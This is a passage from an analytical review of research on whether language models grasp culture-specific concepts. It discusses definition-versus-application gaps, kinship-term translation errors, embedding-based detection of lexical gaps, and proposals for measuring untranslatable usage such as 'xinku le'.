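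Mancoridis and colleagues reply in part by presenting selected errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. They also ran a simulation with a larger keystone, in which a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly before the researchers checked whether it could answer ten further questions. Adding questions to the keystone improved later performance only modestly. Random slips would have the same effect, so this result is limited evidence that models lack the concept. A model that gets a quarter of all questions wrong at random has about a 6 per cent chance of answering ten in a row correctly, however many it has already passed. Slipping that often would be a serious fault in a chatbot, but a different one from lacking the concept.

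A study of mathematics offers better evidence that not all errors are slips. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, wrote quizzes on concepts from an algebra textbook and gave small models each question four times with the answer options in different orders. Qwen2-Math-7B answered 74 per cent of the original questions correctly, but got all four versions right for only 46 per cent. Gao and colleagues see the drop as a sign that the model relies on shallow cues, though some drop is inevitable. If its errors had been independent slips, it would have got all four versions right only about 31 per cent of the time. The errors therefore cluster on particular questions, as they would if the model had not grasped particular things.

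The LessWrong post's main objection is that people do this too, since students memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding the subject. If so, F_h includes interpretations that get the definition right but go wrong elsewhere, and a definition is not a keystone even for people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of chess players who may know the rules but struggle to play out a few moves in their heads. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tasks to people, so their view that no human would produce these combinations of answers rests on their own judgment. The LessWrong writer doubts that people would get 20 to 30 per cent wrong, but that is also a guess. Counting how often each psychologist disagreed with the other two would at least have given a rough baseline for the Reddit posts.

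The objection that people can also recite definitions they do not understand gives testers little reason to put more trust in a model's definition of dapdaphada.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept may have a slightly wrong but consistent idea of it, or no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false instances of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, they asked each model whether each text it had written was an instance. Their incoherence score is the rate of disagreement, doubled for the same reason as before. The average was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves 11 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64, contradicting itself on nearly a third of its examples, while the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03.

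Their automated procedure for finding potemkins also relies on models grading their own answers. It starts from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. When a model answered an MMLU question correctly, it had to write five more questions about the same concept, answer them and grade its answers. It also had to write and grade a subtly wrong version of each answer, to catch models that mark everything correct. In one case, Claude correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and graded that answer as wrong.

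The average potemkin rate by this method was 0.62, which means that 31 per cent of the grades were not what they should have been. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because each mismatch means the model got either the answer or the grade wrong, and the procedure misses any wrong answer that the model approves. But it is a lower bound on errors, some of which may have little to do with the concept. The model had to fail any answer whose reasoning was not completely correct, and accidentally writing a right answer when it was trying to write a wrong one also counted as an error. Oddly, o3-mini, the most coherent of the nine models, did slightly worse than average here, perhaps because it set itself harder questions.

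Checking a model against itself has a more basic weakness with culture-specific concepts, because the model can misunderstand a word consistently. Suppose a model always uses dapdaphada to mean "frustrating". When asked for an example, it might write about a savings offer that closed an hour ago, and it would later agree that the same text was a case of dapdaphada. It could score 0 for incoherence, the best possible result, and it would take a Korean speaker to point out the mistake.

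### Newer models

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), co-written by one of the original researchers, applied the same idea to ten more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It tested them on 491 concepts that the models had identified in questions from existing benchmarks. The study did not rerun the 2025 benchmark, but two of its twelve tests closely resemble the earlier test of incoherence. Converted to the 2025 scale, the average score was 0.11 when models had written valid examples and 0.33 when they had written invalid ones. GPT-5.2 scored 0.14 and 0.31. The two studies cannot show a trend because they used different concepts, but models clearly still contradict themselves. Mistral Large did worse than chance on the invalid examples. This suggests that the question, which asked whether a text was "an invalid example", gave it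 more trouble than the concepts did.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also looked at medical errors that physicians had confirmed. The models that gave the most consistent answers also repeated more of these errors, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. This pattern appeared only between models; within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict errors on it. The comparison is tentative because it covers so few models, but the result is what one would expect if some models are consistently wrong, like the one that always takes dapdaphada to mean "frustrating".

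Models may also be less reliable on definitions than the 94.2 per cent suggests. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard, made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping words, and asked models whether the true and false versions were correct. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 rejected 96 per cent of the false definitions but accepted only 33 per cent of the true ones. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 75 per cent of the true definitions and 37 per cent of the false. GPT-5.2's low score on true definitions is partly due to how complete it required a definition to be. In a sample of its mistaken rejections, 62 per cent of the explanations were sound but stricter than the standard.

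One error that Ejaz and colleagues describe is especially relevant to glosses. Standby redundancy means keeping spare parts idle until a primary part fails. The researchers deleted the words about the primary part, and GPT-5.2 approved the incomplete definition while including the missing condition in its own explanation. The model had enough engineering background to supply the condition, but it didn't report the omission. The short gloss of dapdaphada also omits information, and a model without the background to supply it would have no sign that anything was missing.

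The gap between explaining and applying knowledge also appears in medicine. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for medical AI, reports that models do substantially worse at making decisions about particular patients than at explaining medicine. It attributes this partly to models omitting key qualifications even when the prompt contains all the relevant information.

A hint can sometimes close much of the gap between explaining a concept and using it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, used short stories with two possible answers to each question. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was right 99.4 per cent of the time about a character's state of mind but only 28.9 per cent of the time about what the character would do next. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the model systematically predicted the wrong behaviour. A reminder about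 the character's state of mind raised the score to 63.2 per cent, so at least part of the gap was a failure to access knowledge the model already had. Giving a model a short definition can serve as a similar check for culture-specific words.

Reasoning may also help, according to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), which examines how models including GPT-5 and Claude perform on tasks about what other people believe. The paper also notes that users cannot switch off reasoning in some models, so it is hard to tell how much reasoning contributes to their performance.

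None of these studies establishes what is in F_l, but *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares models directly with people, using two earlier experiments in which people listed properties of abstract concepts. Models relied much more on verbal associations than people did, and larger models did not appear to come closer to the human pattern. Language models also sorted the answers into categories, which could have introduced some bias. And two people can associate different things with "justice" while agreeing about which acts are just. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that models will misunderstand a concept in the same few ways that people do.

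### Glosses copied across the web

The 2025 study tested no words that are famous for being untranslatable, so its potemkin rates don't cover dapdaphada or iktsuarpok. Its list includes the haiku, which is Japanese in origin, but English has borrowed the word and given it a standard definition. Accismus, a term from rhetoric for pretending to refuse something one wants, is the closest concept on the list to a culture-specific courtesy. It resembles part of taarof, a Persian system of politeness that other researchers have tested with social scenes.

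A model is arguably more likely to be able to explain a concept without being able to use it when English has no word for the concept. Many English-language websites publish lists of such words, and the lists tend to borrow from one another, so the same short gloss can appear on many pages with only small changes. If fifty websites all illustrate iktsuarpok with a pizza delivery, they provide only one example between them. English speakers rarely use these words except to explain them, and most of the sentences in which someone uses the word in earnest, or chooses a different word because it doesn't fit, are in the source language. A model trained mainly on English text could therefore see the gloss many times but hardly any judgments about whether the word fits a particular case.

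This would make a definition even weaker evidence than it was for the concepts in the 2025 study. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy has usually worked through a few cases of it. But an English speaker who recites the gloss of iktsuarpok may have just read it on a list, so reciting it doesn't show that she can use the word as Inuit speakers do. Even for people, a definition of one of these words is a keystone only if they grew up with the language.

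No experiment has yet isolated the effect of copied glosses, and the nearest evidence again comes from mathematics. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o could correctly recite the rational root theorem, a rule about which fractions can solve certain equations. The rule sets one condition for the top of the fraction and another for the bottom. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a problem in which the two were swapped, it followed the familiar pattern and got the answer wrong. It also misapplied other concepts that it could then define correctly. A much-repeated gloss might similarly push a model towards the stock example when the case calls for something else. But the theorem result shows only that a model can recite a rule without following it, and leaves open whether the number of copies made any difference.

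The risk may be small for some words. Multilingual models will have been trained on many Korean sentences that use dapdaphada. If what they learn there carries over to questions about the word in English, a hundred copies of the gloss will do little harm. The risk should be greater for iktsuarpok, because there is far less text in Inuit languages for a model to learn from.

A tester could check whether copied glosses create an illusion of understanding by pairing famous words with obscure ones from the same language, matched for how often they occur in that language's own texts. Models would define both sets of words and apply them to new situations that native speakers had already judged. If copied glosses do create this illusion, the models should define the famous words better than the obscure ones but apply them no better.

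## Concepts that one language has a word for and another does not

It is easier to find out whether a language has a word for something than whether its speakers have the concept, so researchers looking for places where language technology might mishandle another culture have often started with lexical gaps. Many have studied family relations, because languages group relatives in very different ways but the relations themselves, such as mother's elder brother, are undisputed.

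### What counts as a gap

In the strict sense, a language has a lexical gap when it has no single word for a concept. In the broad sense, it has a gap only if it has no set phrase for the concept either. Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues (2022), in *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons*, use the broad sense. They accept "elder brother" as an English term because people use it as a fixed expression. Speakers put together "father's elder brother" only when they need it, so English has a gap there. They also disregard words that most speakers don't know, such as "nibling" for a niece or nephew.

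The broad sense is closer to how people talk, but it requires someone to decide which phrases are fixed, and native speakers can disagree about "paternal uncle" or "younger sibling". Jung and colleagues avoided this problem in EVOKE, their list of Korean and English emotion words, by treating a word as translatable only if a single word in the other language has the same meaning. Two bilingual speakers judged the words using dictionaries. Each language has words that the other lacks. For example, English "dismay" has no exact Korean equivalent.

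Whether a language has a word for a concept, in the strict sense, depends partly on spelling. Hungarian *nagytestvér* ("elder sibling") combines the words for "big" and "sibling", and counts as one word because it is written without a space. English "big brother" has the same structure but counts as two words.

In *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects*, Khalilia, Bella and colleagues (2023) compared sibling terms in eight languages, four of which appear below. A dash marks a gap in the strict sense.

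| Meaning | English | Japanese | Hungarian | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling | sibling | – | testvér | sedulur |
| Elder sibling | – | – | nagytestvér | – |
| Younger sibling | – | – | kistestvér | adhi |
| Brother | brother | – | – | – |
| Sister | sister | – | – | – |
| Elder brother | – | ani | báty | kangmas |
| Elder sister | – | ane | nővér | mbakyu |
| Younger brother | – | otōto | öcs | – |
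| Younger sister | – | imōto | húg | – |

Some entries are arguable. For example, Japanese speakers often use *kyōdai*, literally "brothers", for siblings of either sex. But "brother" is hard to translate because the other three languages in the table have no word that covers both older and younger brothers but not sisters.

### An elder brother who is three years younger

On 20 December 2021, Khishigsuren and colleagues used Google Translate to translate "My brother is three years younger than me" into five languages. The Russian was correct, because Russian has a general word for a brother. The Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Mongolian translations described an elder brother who was three years younger than the speaker. The Korean also implied that the speaker was male, since Korean women use a different word for an elder brother.

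The English word "brother" doesn't specify relative age, but the rest of the sentence shows whether to use Hungarian *báty* (elder brother) or *öcs* (younger brother). Anyone who understood *báty* would know that it can't refer to someone younger than the speaker. Khalilia and colleagues report a similar error in Javanese, where "my sister is ten years older than me" became "my younger sibling is ten years older than me", even though Javanese has a word for an elder sister. An Arabic translation used the word for a male cousin in a sentence about a cousin giving birth.

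Khishigsuren and colleagues also tried to measure how far such translations differ in meaning from the original. They arranged 198 kinship concepts in a hierarchy, with "brother" above "elder brother" and "younger brother", and recorded 37,370 gaps across 699 languages. They took most of these gaps from an older ethnographic survey and inferred others by rule from the words in Wiktionary. They then ran 50 English sentences with kinship terms through Google Translate and counted the steps in the hierarchy between the intended meaning and the translated word's meaning. Confusing an elder brother with a younger one counts as two steps, up to "brother" and down again.

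In all five languages, the average error was larger for sentences that involved a gap. For Korean it was 1.58 steps, compared with 0.90 for all sentences. Khishigsuren and colleagues conclude that gaps are a weak point of machine translation, but much of the error in Mongolian must have come from poor translation in general. The Mongolian average was 1.33 steps for sentences with a gap and 1.12 overall. If each of the twelve Mongolian gaps fell in a separate sentence, the other 38 sentences were still about one step out on average.

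Khalilia and colleagues extended the survey to seven Arabic dialects and three languages of Indonesia, and recorded 223 words and 1,619 gaps. Even closely related dialects differed. For example, Gulf Arabic has a term for a mother's elder brother, while Moroccan Arabic has only the general term for a mother's brother. All seven dialects have a term for a "breastfeeding brother", a boy nursed by the same woman as oneself, but their starting list of concepts did not include him. The English gloss identifies him exactly, but a reader who knew only the gloss might not realise that, under Islamic law, a woman may not marry her breastfeeding brother.

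For each Arabic dialect, one native speaker listed the words it has and the concepts it has no word for, and another expert checked the list. The Algerian contributor reported that Algerian Arabic had no word for an elder sister, but the checker found one. A native speaker's report that a word does not exist therefore needs checking.

### Family words in newer models

Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, tested five language models that anyone can download. They asked each model for a birthday greeting or a wedding invitation in Hindi, Tamil or Korean, addressed to a relative. The prompt gave the exact relationship, such as "my father's elder brother", so the models did not have to guess it, unlike with "brother" in the translation example. The best model, GLM-5.1, used an accepted term for the relative in 72 per cent of its messages, compared with 49 per cent for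 Kimi-K2.6 and 24 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B.

Two of the models also had to choose the right term from four options. GPT-OSS-120B chose correctly 91 per cent of the time but used an accepted term in only 36 per cent of the corresponding messages. For Llama, the figures were 78 and 24 per cent.

Pardasani and Singh are cautious about concluding that the models know these words but fail to use them, which would be an access failure. When the models chose from a list, the options always included the answer, the wrong ones were often easy to eliminate, and the model did not have to spell anything. Llama chose correctly for every Korean relation but scored zero when writing Korean messages. The zero does not measure how well it understands Korean family relations, because Llama wrote Korean in Latin letters and the scoring program accepted only Korean script.

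Another weakness was that the program accepted the expected word anywhere in the message, even inside a longer word. The Korean for a mother's mother, *oe-halmeoni*, contains the word for a father's mother, *halmeoni*, so a model that used the maternal term for the paternal grandmother would have passed. The program also rejected plain *halmeoni* for a mother's mother, although many Koreans call her that.

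Other errors are harder to attribute to the scoring. About half of the failed messages contained a different kinship term from the list. In Hindi, GPT-OSS scored 90 percentage points higher on five relations through the father than on the matching relations through the mother. It also used *dadi*, the word for a father's mother, for a mother's mother. The gap was only 3 points for GLM-5.1 on the same relations, so it is not a limitation of language models in general.

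GPT-OSS might treat *dadi* as if it meant "grandmother", which covers the mothers of both parents. Or it might distinguish the two and still produce the more common word. A tester could tell it that a woman is someone's *dadi* and ask whether she is the mother of that person's father or mother. If the model always answered correctly, the problem would be in its choice of words rather than its grasp of the term.

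Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual in Name Only*, found kinship errors in longer texts. They had GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 write 93 stories in Urdu, and a native speaker marked the mistakes. Misused kinship terms were the most common problem in sentences that contradicted their context. In one DeepSeek story, a character visits the mother's side of the family, and the narrator calls the maternal grandmother by the word for a paternal grandmother. Most of the cultural and contextual errors remained when the prompt included examples.

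Adeeba and colleagues conclude that the models produce Urdu words while relying on English meanings. That would explain the grandmother example, but errors of context were a small share of the errors they found. One of their main examples also seems to be wrong. In a Qwen story, a man writes to his sister and calls her son *bhanja*, which means "sister's son". They say he should have used the word for a brother's son, but as they describe the scene, *bhanja* was correct.

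### What a missing word costs people

The linguist Roman Jakobson wrote in 1959 that languages "differ essentially in what they must convey and not in what they may convey". Hungarian speakers, for example, ordinarily have to choose between a word for an older brother and a word for a younger one, while English speakers can specify this or leave it out. If Jakobson was right, lacking a word for a concept should matter little, since people can use a phrase instead.

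Rissman, Liu and Lupyan (2023), in *Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication*, tested how well people communicate concepts that their language has no common word for. The Chinese word *tiáowèipǐn* covers things that cooks use to flavour food, including pepper, sugar and soy sauce. English "seasonings" seems too narrow for this and "ingredients" too broad. English has "beverage", while Chinese has separate words for alcoholic and non-alcoholic drinks. They chose ten category words in each language that lacked a common equivalent in the other.

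One participant saw a grid of nine words, three of them highlighted, and wrote a clue to the highlighted words. If the concept was "beverage", the highlighted words might be wine, coffee and juice, and the others might include vinegar and oil so that "liquids" would be a poor clue. A second participant, who spoke the same language, saw the grid without the highlighting and used the clue to pick out the words. In total, 157 people wrote clues and 210 used them.

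English speakers picked out 88 per cent of the highlighted words when English had a word for the category and 82 per cent when only Chinese did. Chinese speakers picked out 87 per cent when Chinese had the word and 83 per cent when only English did. People therefore did slightly worse when their language lacked the word. Having the word helped only when the clue contained it, as about a third of clues did when it was available.

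Rissman and colleagues asked other participants to rate how similar pairs of items were, to test whether having a word for a category affected how people thought about it. Chinese has a common word for landscape features such as mountains, valleys and rivers, but the study found no difference in how similar Chinese and English speakers rated these features. That doesn't prove there is no difference, and the participants saw each pair without the rest of the grid. Still, the simplest reading is that the English speakers could already group these features together and lacked only a quick way to tell someone else about the group.

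The researchers deliberately chose categories that were familiar in both countries, so their experiment shows that people can have a concept without a word for it, but not what happens when the concept is also unfamiliar. An English speaker who has cooked dinner knows most of what she needs to understand *tiáowèipǐn*, but she may have had no experience that would help her work out when Koreans use *dapdaphada*.

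### Detecting gaps from word vectors

Researchers can find gaps among kinship terms by listing the possible relations and checking which ones a language names. They have no comparable list for emotions because psychologists disagree about how to classify them. In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) instead used multilingual language models' representations of words to look for gaps, and checked the results against EVOKE.

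A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding. Words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar vectors, and in a bilingual model, so can translations. A Korean word's vector should therefore be close to some English word's vector if the Korean word has an English equivalent, and farther from all of them if it doesn't.

The researchers used emotion adjectives that sound natural in both "I am X" and "I feel X". The Korean set had 209 words with one English translation each and 19 "gap words" with none. The English set had 235 words with one Korean translation each and 27 gap words. The researchers put every word into "I am X", or the Korean equivalent, and took its vector from models trained only on Korean and English. They kept the ten combinations of model and embedding type that best separated real translation pairs from mismatched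 ones.

The usual measure of closeness between vectors is the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. But some vectors are close to a great many others, so a high cosine may not mean much. The researchers corrected for this with cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), a measure that Conneau and colleagues introduced in 2017. For a Korean word x and an English word y, the formula is

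CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here r(x) is the average cosine between x and its ten nearest English words, and r(y) is the average cosine between y and its ten nearest Korean words. The score is high when x and y are closer to each other than either is, on average, to its nearest words in the other language.

In an invented example, a Korean word has a cosine of 0.70 with its nearest English word, and the two averages are 0.55 and 0.60, so its score is 1.40 − 1.15 = 0.25. A second Korean word also has a cosine of 0.70 with its nearest English word, but its averages are 0.66 and 0.68, so its score is 0.06. Several English words are almost equally close to the second word, as one might expect if translators render it differently from one sentence to the next.

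Jung and colleagues calculated the score between each word and its nearest neighbour in the other language. They repeated this with different ways of processing the vectors, such as rotating one language's vectors to line up with the other's, and with 100 random divisions of the words into training and test sets, which gave 4,000 versions for each language. Gap words tended to score lower than other words in 94 per cent of the Korean versions and 97 per cent of the English ones, but these figures include versions where the tendency was slight.

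They then trained a logistic classifier, a simple statistical model that turned each word's scores into a probability that it was a gap word. They tested it on each word after training it on all the others. The table gives the results for the version that used unrotated vectors. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen gap word a higher probability than a randomly chosen translatable word, and guessing would give 0.5.

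| | Korean words | English words |
|---|---|---|
| Words with a translation | 209 | 235 |
| Gap words | 19 | 27 |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gap words found | 18 | 26 |

The Korean word that the classifier missed, *gigomanjanghada*, has two meanings, and only one of them lacks an English equivalent. The English word it missed was "lovesick", perhaps because it is a compound.

The classifier found 44 of the 46 gap words, but it also flagged many words that do have translations. Jung and colleagues describe its precision, the share of flagged words that are real gaps, as moderate. It found 18 of the 19 Korean gap words, and if it had raised very few false alarms, its AUC would have been well above 0.81. An AUC of 0.81 implies that it wrongly flagged at least 30 Korean words, so at most 18 of 48 flagged words, or 38 per cent, were real gaps. For English, the maximum is 26 of 75, or 35 per cent.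 This is precise enough for the use they propose, shortening the list that bilingual experts have to check.

### What a distant vector means

Jung and colleagues introduce their work by saying that many lexical gaps involve culture-specific concepts that models fail to capture. But a low score in their experiment may mean that the model has kept a Korean concept separate from its English neighbours. If a model treated dapdaphada as just another word for "frustrating", the two vectors would probably be close together and the score would be high, as for an ordinary pair of translations. A tester looking for concepts that a model has merged with English ones should therefore start with the gap words that have the highest scores.

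Alternatively, the model may have seen the word too rarely to learn a reliable vector for it. The classifier receives only similarity scores, so it cannot distinguish a well-learned but unusual word from a poorly learned one. The vectors are noisy even for words that have a translation. With the best processing method, the nearest neighbour was the correct translation only about 42 per cent of the time. Comparing gap words with translatable words that are equally common in Korean text would help separate the two explanations.

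But even a reliable and distinct vector would not show that the model has the concept of dapdaphada. The model might distinguish the word from "frustrating" only because Koreans use it in different grammatical patterns or when discussing different subjects. It could still wrongly apply the word to the savings offer that closed an hour ago.

### Concepts without words, and words without concepts

A language can lack a word for a concept that its speakers understand. EVOKE lists no one-word Korean equivalent for the adjective "lovesick", but Korean has a noun, *sangsabyeong*, for the sickness of longing for someone. Likewise, English speakers easily understand what an elder brother is, even though they need two words to say it.

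Anthropology offers a reason to take missing words seriously: people tend to coin words for the distinctions they often need. If a community has never needed a distinction, its members may lack the concept as well as the word. This is plausible for the concept of breastfeeding brothers in places where nursing creates no kinship. The argument is weaker for feelings, because people can have a feeling frequently without needing to distinguish it from similar ones in conversation. A missing word is therefore a reason to check whether the concept is missing too, but it is poor evidence of that by itself.

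Kinship terms can be defined more precisely than emotion words. "Father's younger brother" is enough to identify a *chacha* in Hindi in nearly every case, whereas the gloss of *dapdaphada* leaves many cases unclear. So if a model reads the full description of a relative and still picks the wrong term, it must have failed to connect the description with the word, or to use that connection when writing. But the description leaves out the duties and forms of respect that speakers attach to these relatives, so even perfect scores on kinship terms would not show that a model understands the relationships as speakers do.

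*The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) shows how a model can be given a word and its definition and still be unable to use it. The experiment tested four models on 500 family problems, each written once in ordinary words and once in invented words that the prompt defined. In one problem, Adam and Kevin are married and Iris is Kevin's parent, and the question is how Adam is related to Iris. All four models correctly answered "son-in-law" when the problem used ordinary words. When the prompt replaced marriage with "fep" and parenthood with "wug", and defined both, three models answered "husband" and the fourth answered "brother-in-law".

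The models could evidently reason about marriage and parenthood, at least in this problem, but they still got it wrong when the problem used new words defined to mean the same things. A model that had learned iktsuarpok mainly from its gloss might fail in the same way.

Research on question answering suggests that models can also have a concept that they fail to connect with a word. Jung and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Ebrahimi and von der Wense that used questions involving lexical gaps in English, with versions in Catalan, German, Farsi, Hindi and Vietnamese. Models answered worse with machine translations than with ideal ones. They also did worse working directly in the other languages than with an ideal English translation, and both differences were larger for languages less like English. If a model answers correctly when given the right English phrase, it can use the distinction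 once it is spelled out, so its failure in the original language looks more like a failure to connect the word with the concept than a missing concept.

An ideal translation can do this only if somebody knows which distinction to spell out. The distinction is easy to identify for a word meaning "mother's elder brother" and much harder to identify for "dapdaphada".

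## Terms whose use no translation preserves

Chinese speakers say *xinku le* (辛苦了), literally something like "that was hard work", to acknowledge the effort another person has made. A manager might say it to a team that has stayed late, and "good job" would be a reasonable translation. A customer might also say it to a courier at the door, where "good job" would sound like an evaluation and most English speakers would say "thanks". English has a suitable phrase for each occasion, but no single phrase that people use across the same range of occasions as *xinku le*.

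Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, argue that terms like this undermine the usual way of testing multilingual models. They make the same argument about honorifics, evidentials (grammatical markers of how a speaker knows something) and words whose meaning has shifted over the centuries. Most translation tests compare a model's output with a reference translation that the testers treat as correct. This assumes that every concept in one language has an equivalent in the other, and that translating there and back returns the original meaning, apart from some noise from idioms. Hsieh and Lian call this the Translation-Isomorphism Assumption.

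### A concept as a cloud of uses

Hsieh and Lian's alternative is to represent a concept by how people use it. A researcher collects many real sentences from one period that contain the term and runs them through an encoder, a model that turns text into vectors. The term's vector depends on the sentence around it, so each use gives a slightly different point. Hsieh and Lian call the set of points a usage cloud. They expect the cloud for *xinku le* to have four regions, which the invented scenes below illustrate, and the cloud for "good job" to have no such divisions.

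| Setting | Someone says *xinku le* | How "good job" might sound |
|---|---|---|
| Superior to subordinate | A manager passes a team still at work | Natural, if the work went well |
| Between peers | One nurse takes over from another | A little like an appraisal |
| Service encounter | A customer takes a parcel from a courier | Condescending |
| Irony | A cook greets her brother, who has slept all afternoon | Sarcastic too, though it suits a blunder better |

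If the reference translation is "good job" in all four scenes, a model that writes "good job" every time gets full marks.

To say what such a test misses, Hsieh and Lian define an alignment map τ, which pairs each use of the source term with a use of the target term. A good map has to meet two conditions. Lexical faithfulness (M1) requires the centres of the two clouds to match:

‖τ(μ_A) − μ_B‖ < ε

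Here μ_A and μ_B are the average points of the source cloud Φ_A and the target cloud Φ_B, and ε is a tolerance. Structural faithfulness (M2) requires uses that were close neighbours in the source cloud to remain close neighbours after mapping:

average over v in Φ_A of | rank(v; Φ_A) − rank(τ(v); τ(Φ_A)) | < δ

The ranks record the order of a use's nearest neighbours, and δ is a second tolerance. Hsieh and Lian compare orders and not distances because encoders tend to spread their vectors unevenly, which makes raw distances misleading. A pair of terms is unalignable if even the best map breaks one of the tolerances:

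minimum over τ of max { M1 violation / ε, M2 violation / δ } > 1

Suppose an encoder represented each use as a single number. Two managers' uses of the Chinese phrase lie at 1 and 2, and two customers' uses lie at 9 and 10, so the average is 5.5. Four uses of an English phrase at 5.0, 5.2, 5.8 and 6.0 have the same average, and pairing the uses in order keeps each use's neighbours in the same order of distance. The two phrases therefore align, even though the English uses lie much closer together. If the English uses all lie at 5.5 instead, the averages still match and M1 holds, but the managers' uses are now as close to the customers' as to each other. No map can restore the order, so the pair is unalignable for a small enough δ.

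Hsieh and Lian describe three ways unalignability can arise. The source language may mark a social or grammatical distinction that the target language lacks, as when Korean honorifics are translated into English. A term's meaning may also have changed over time. The Chinese word *qing* now means feeling or affection, but in classical texts it mainly referred to the actual circumstances of a matter, so no single English word fits both periods. Finally, the target term may cover a simpler category, in which case its cloud resembles the original term's cloud with some dimensions missing.

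The definition is useful because it separates getting the typical meaning right from getting the pattern of use right. "Unalignable" is not an absolute label, since it depends on the tolerances chosen. With strict enough tolerances, nearly every pair would fail, so someone would have to calibrate them on pairs that bilingual speakers consider unproblematic. The map also has to end at real uses of the English phrase. Otherwise, one could shift the whole Chinese cloud until the averages matched, which would meet both conditions perfectly for any pair and leave nothing unalignable.

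A more serious limitation is that the definition compares a term with only one other term. Translators can write "good job" for the manager and "thanks" for the customer, or use one word for classical *qing* and another for modern *qing*. So even if *xinku le* doesn't align with "good job", English may still be able to convey it. Hsieh and Lian also haven't shown the mismatch in real text, since their illustration of the two clouds uses synthetic points.

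### Translation scores by family, resources and script

Hsieh and Lian look for signs of unalignability in existing results. Lian and colleagues (2025) had Gemini-2.5-Flash translate ten sentences per language, in a single run, for 204 languages in FLORES-200, a widely used set of translated sentences. Outright failures were about ten times as common when the model translated out of English as when it translated into English. They scored the output with chrF, which counts short strings of characters shared with a reference translation. For translations out of English, language family and the amount of text and tools available for the language each accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in scores. Script accounted for 17 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

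Hsieh and Lian reason that script should have mattered if models failed mainly because they had seen too little of a language's written form. But a non-significant 17 per cent is weak evidence that script has no effect, and the researchers who ran the test noted that script is correlated with resources. Family is also correlated with resources, so the two figures of 41 per cent, which come from separate analyses, may largely describe the same variation.

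Hsieh and Lian hold that a benchmark with one reference per sentence cannot detect a failure of structural faithfulness, even in principle. If so, low chrF scores like these cannot be evidence of such a failure. But their claim seems too strong, because a benchmark could include *xinku le* in four scenes and give each scene its own reference translation. A model that always wrote "good job" would then lose marks.

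Their other behavioural evidence comes from LOBSTER, a set of 96 puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, where solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 0.64 on Turkic languages and 0.55 on Indo-European ones, but only 0.29 on Papuan and 0.25 on South American languages. Differences in resources could again explain much of this gap. The model's best average, 0.70, was on isolates, languages with no known relatives, so kinship with well-covered languages can't fully explain the scores either. Neither dataset targets phrases like *xinku le*.

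### A pattern in the network that training could not exploit

The most detailed experiment concerns Yami, an endangered Austronesian language of Orchid Island, Taiwan, where about 5,000 Tao people live. Hsieh and Lian asked whether a model can register a regularity internally without being able to use it. They call this a representation–intervention gap and define it as how well a researcher can read a structure from the model's internal activity, minus how much the model's performance changes when the researcher intervenes on that structure.

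Researchers recorded how often each artificial neuron in nine multilingual models fired on text in Yami and in eleven other languages. In all nine models, the three languages with firing patterns most similar to Yami's were Austronesian, like Yami. But when the researchers added more languages, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, which are unrelated to Yami, came out about as close. Languages with more text online had firing patterns further from Yami's, with a correlation of 0.88 between distance and amount of text. The models may have grouped Yami mostly with other languages that were rare in their training data.

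For the intervention, the researchers trained each model further on 24,526 pairs of Yami and Chinese texts. One version limited changes in part of the network to neurons that an existing method had identified as specific to Yami, at most 1 per cent of the total. A second version limited them to the same number of randomly chosen neurons, and a third had no restriction. Both restricted versions left another part of the network, the attention layers, free to adapt. The researchers scored translations with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference and runs from 0 to 100. The Yami-specific version scored 0.29 points higher on average than the random one, with an interval from −0.82 to 1.24, so the experiment showed no advantage. It scored 3.75 points lower than the unrestricted version and did worse in every model.

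Hsieh and Lian caution that with only nine models, finding no advantage doesn't show that the two choices of neuron are equivalent. The attention layers may have done most of the learning in both cases, and the method may pick out neurons that detect which language is present but do little of the translating. They call the study a first test of their hypothesis, not a confirmation.

Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about culture-specific concepts, because the regularity was a similarity between whole languages and the training texts ranged from Bible passages to dictionary entries. To test their hypothesis about concepts, the researchers would need to find the four uses of *xinku le* in a model's activity, change them, and check whether the model then used the phrase with the wrong people.

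### The planned BETEL items

BETEL, a benchmark that Hsieh and Lian describe as still in development, comes closer to testing how people use a term. It builds on the Taiwan Cultural Reference Benchmark. Its five kinds of item cover dialogue, the function of expressions in context, changes of meaning, non-literal language and appropriateness.

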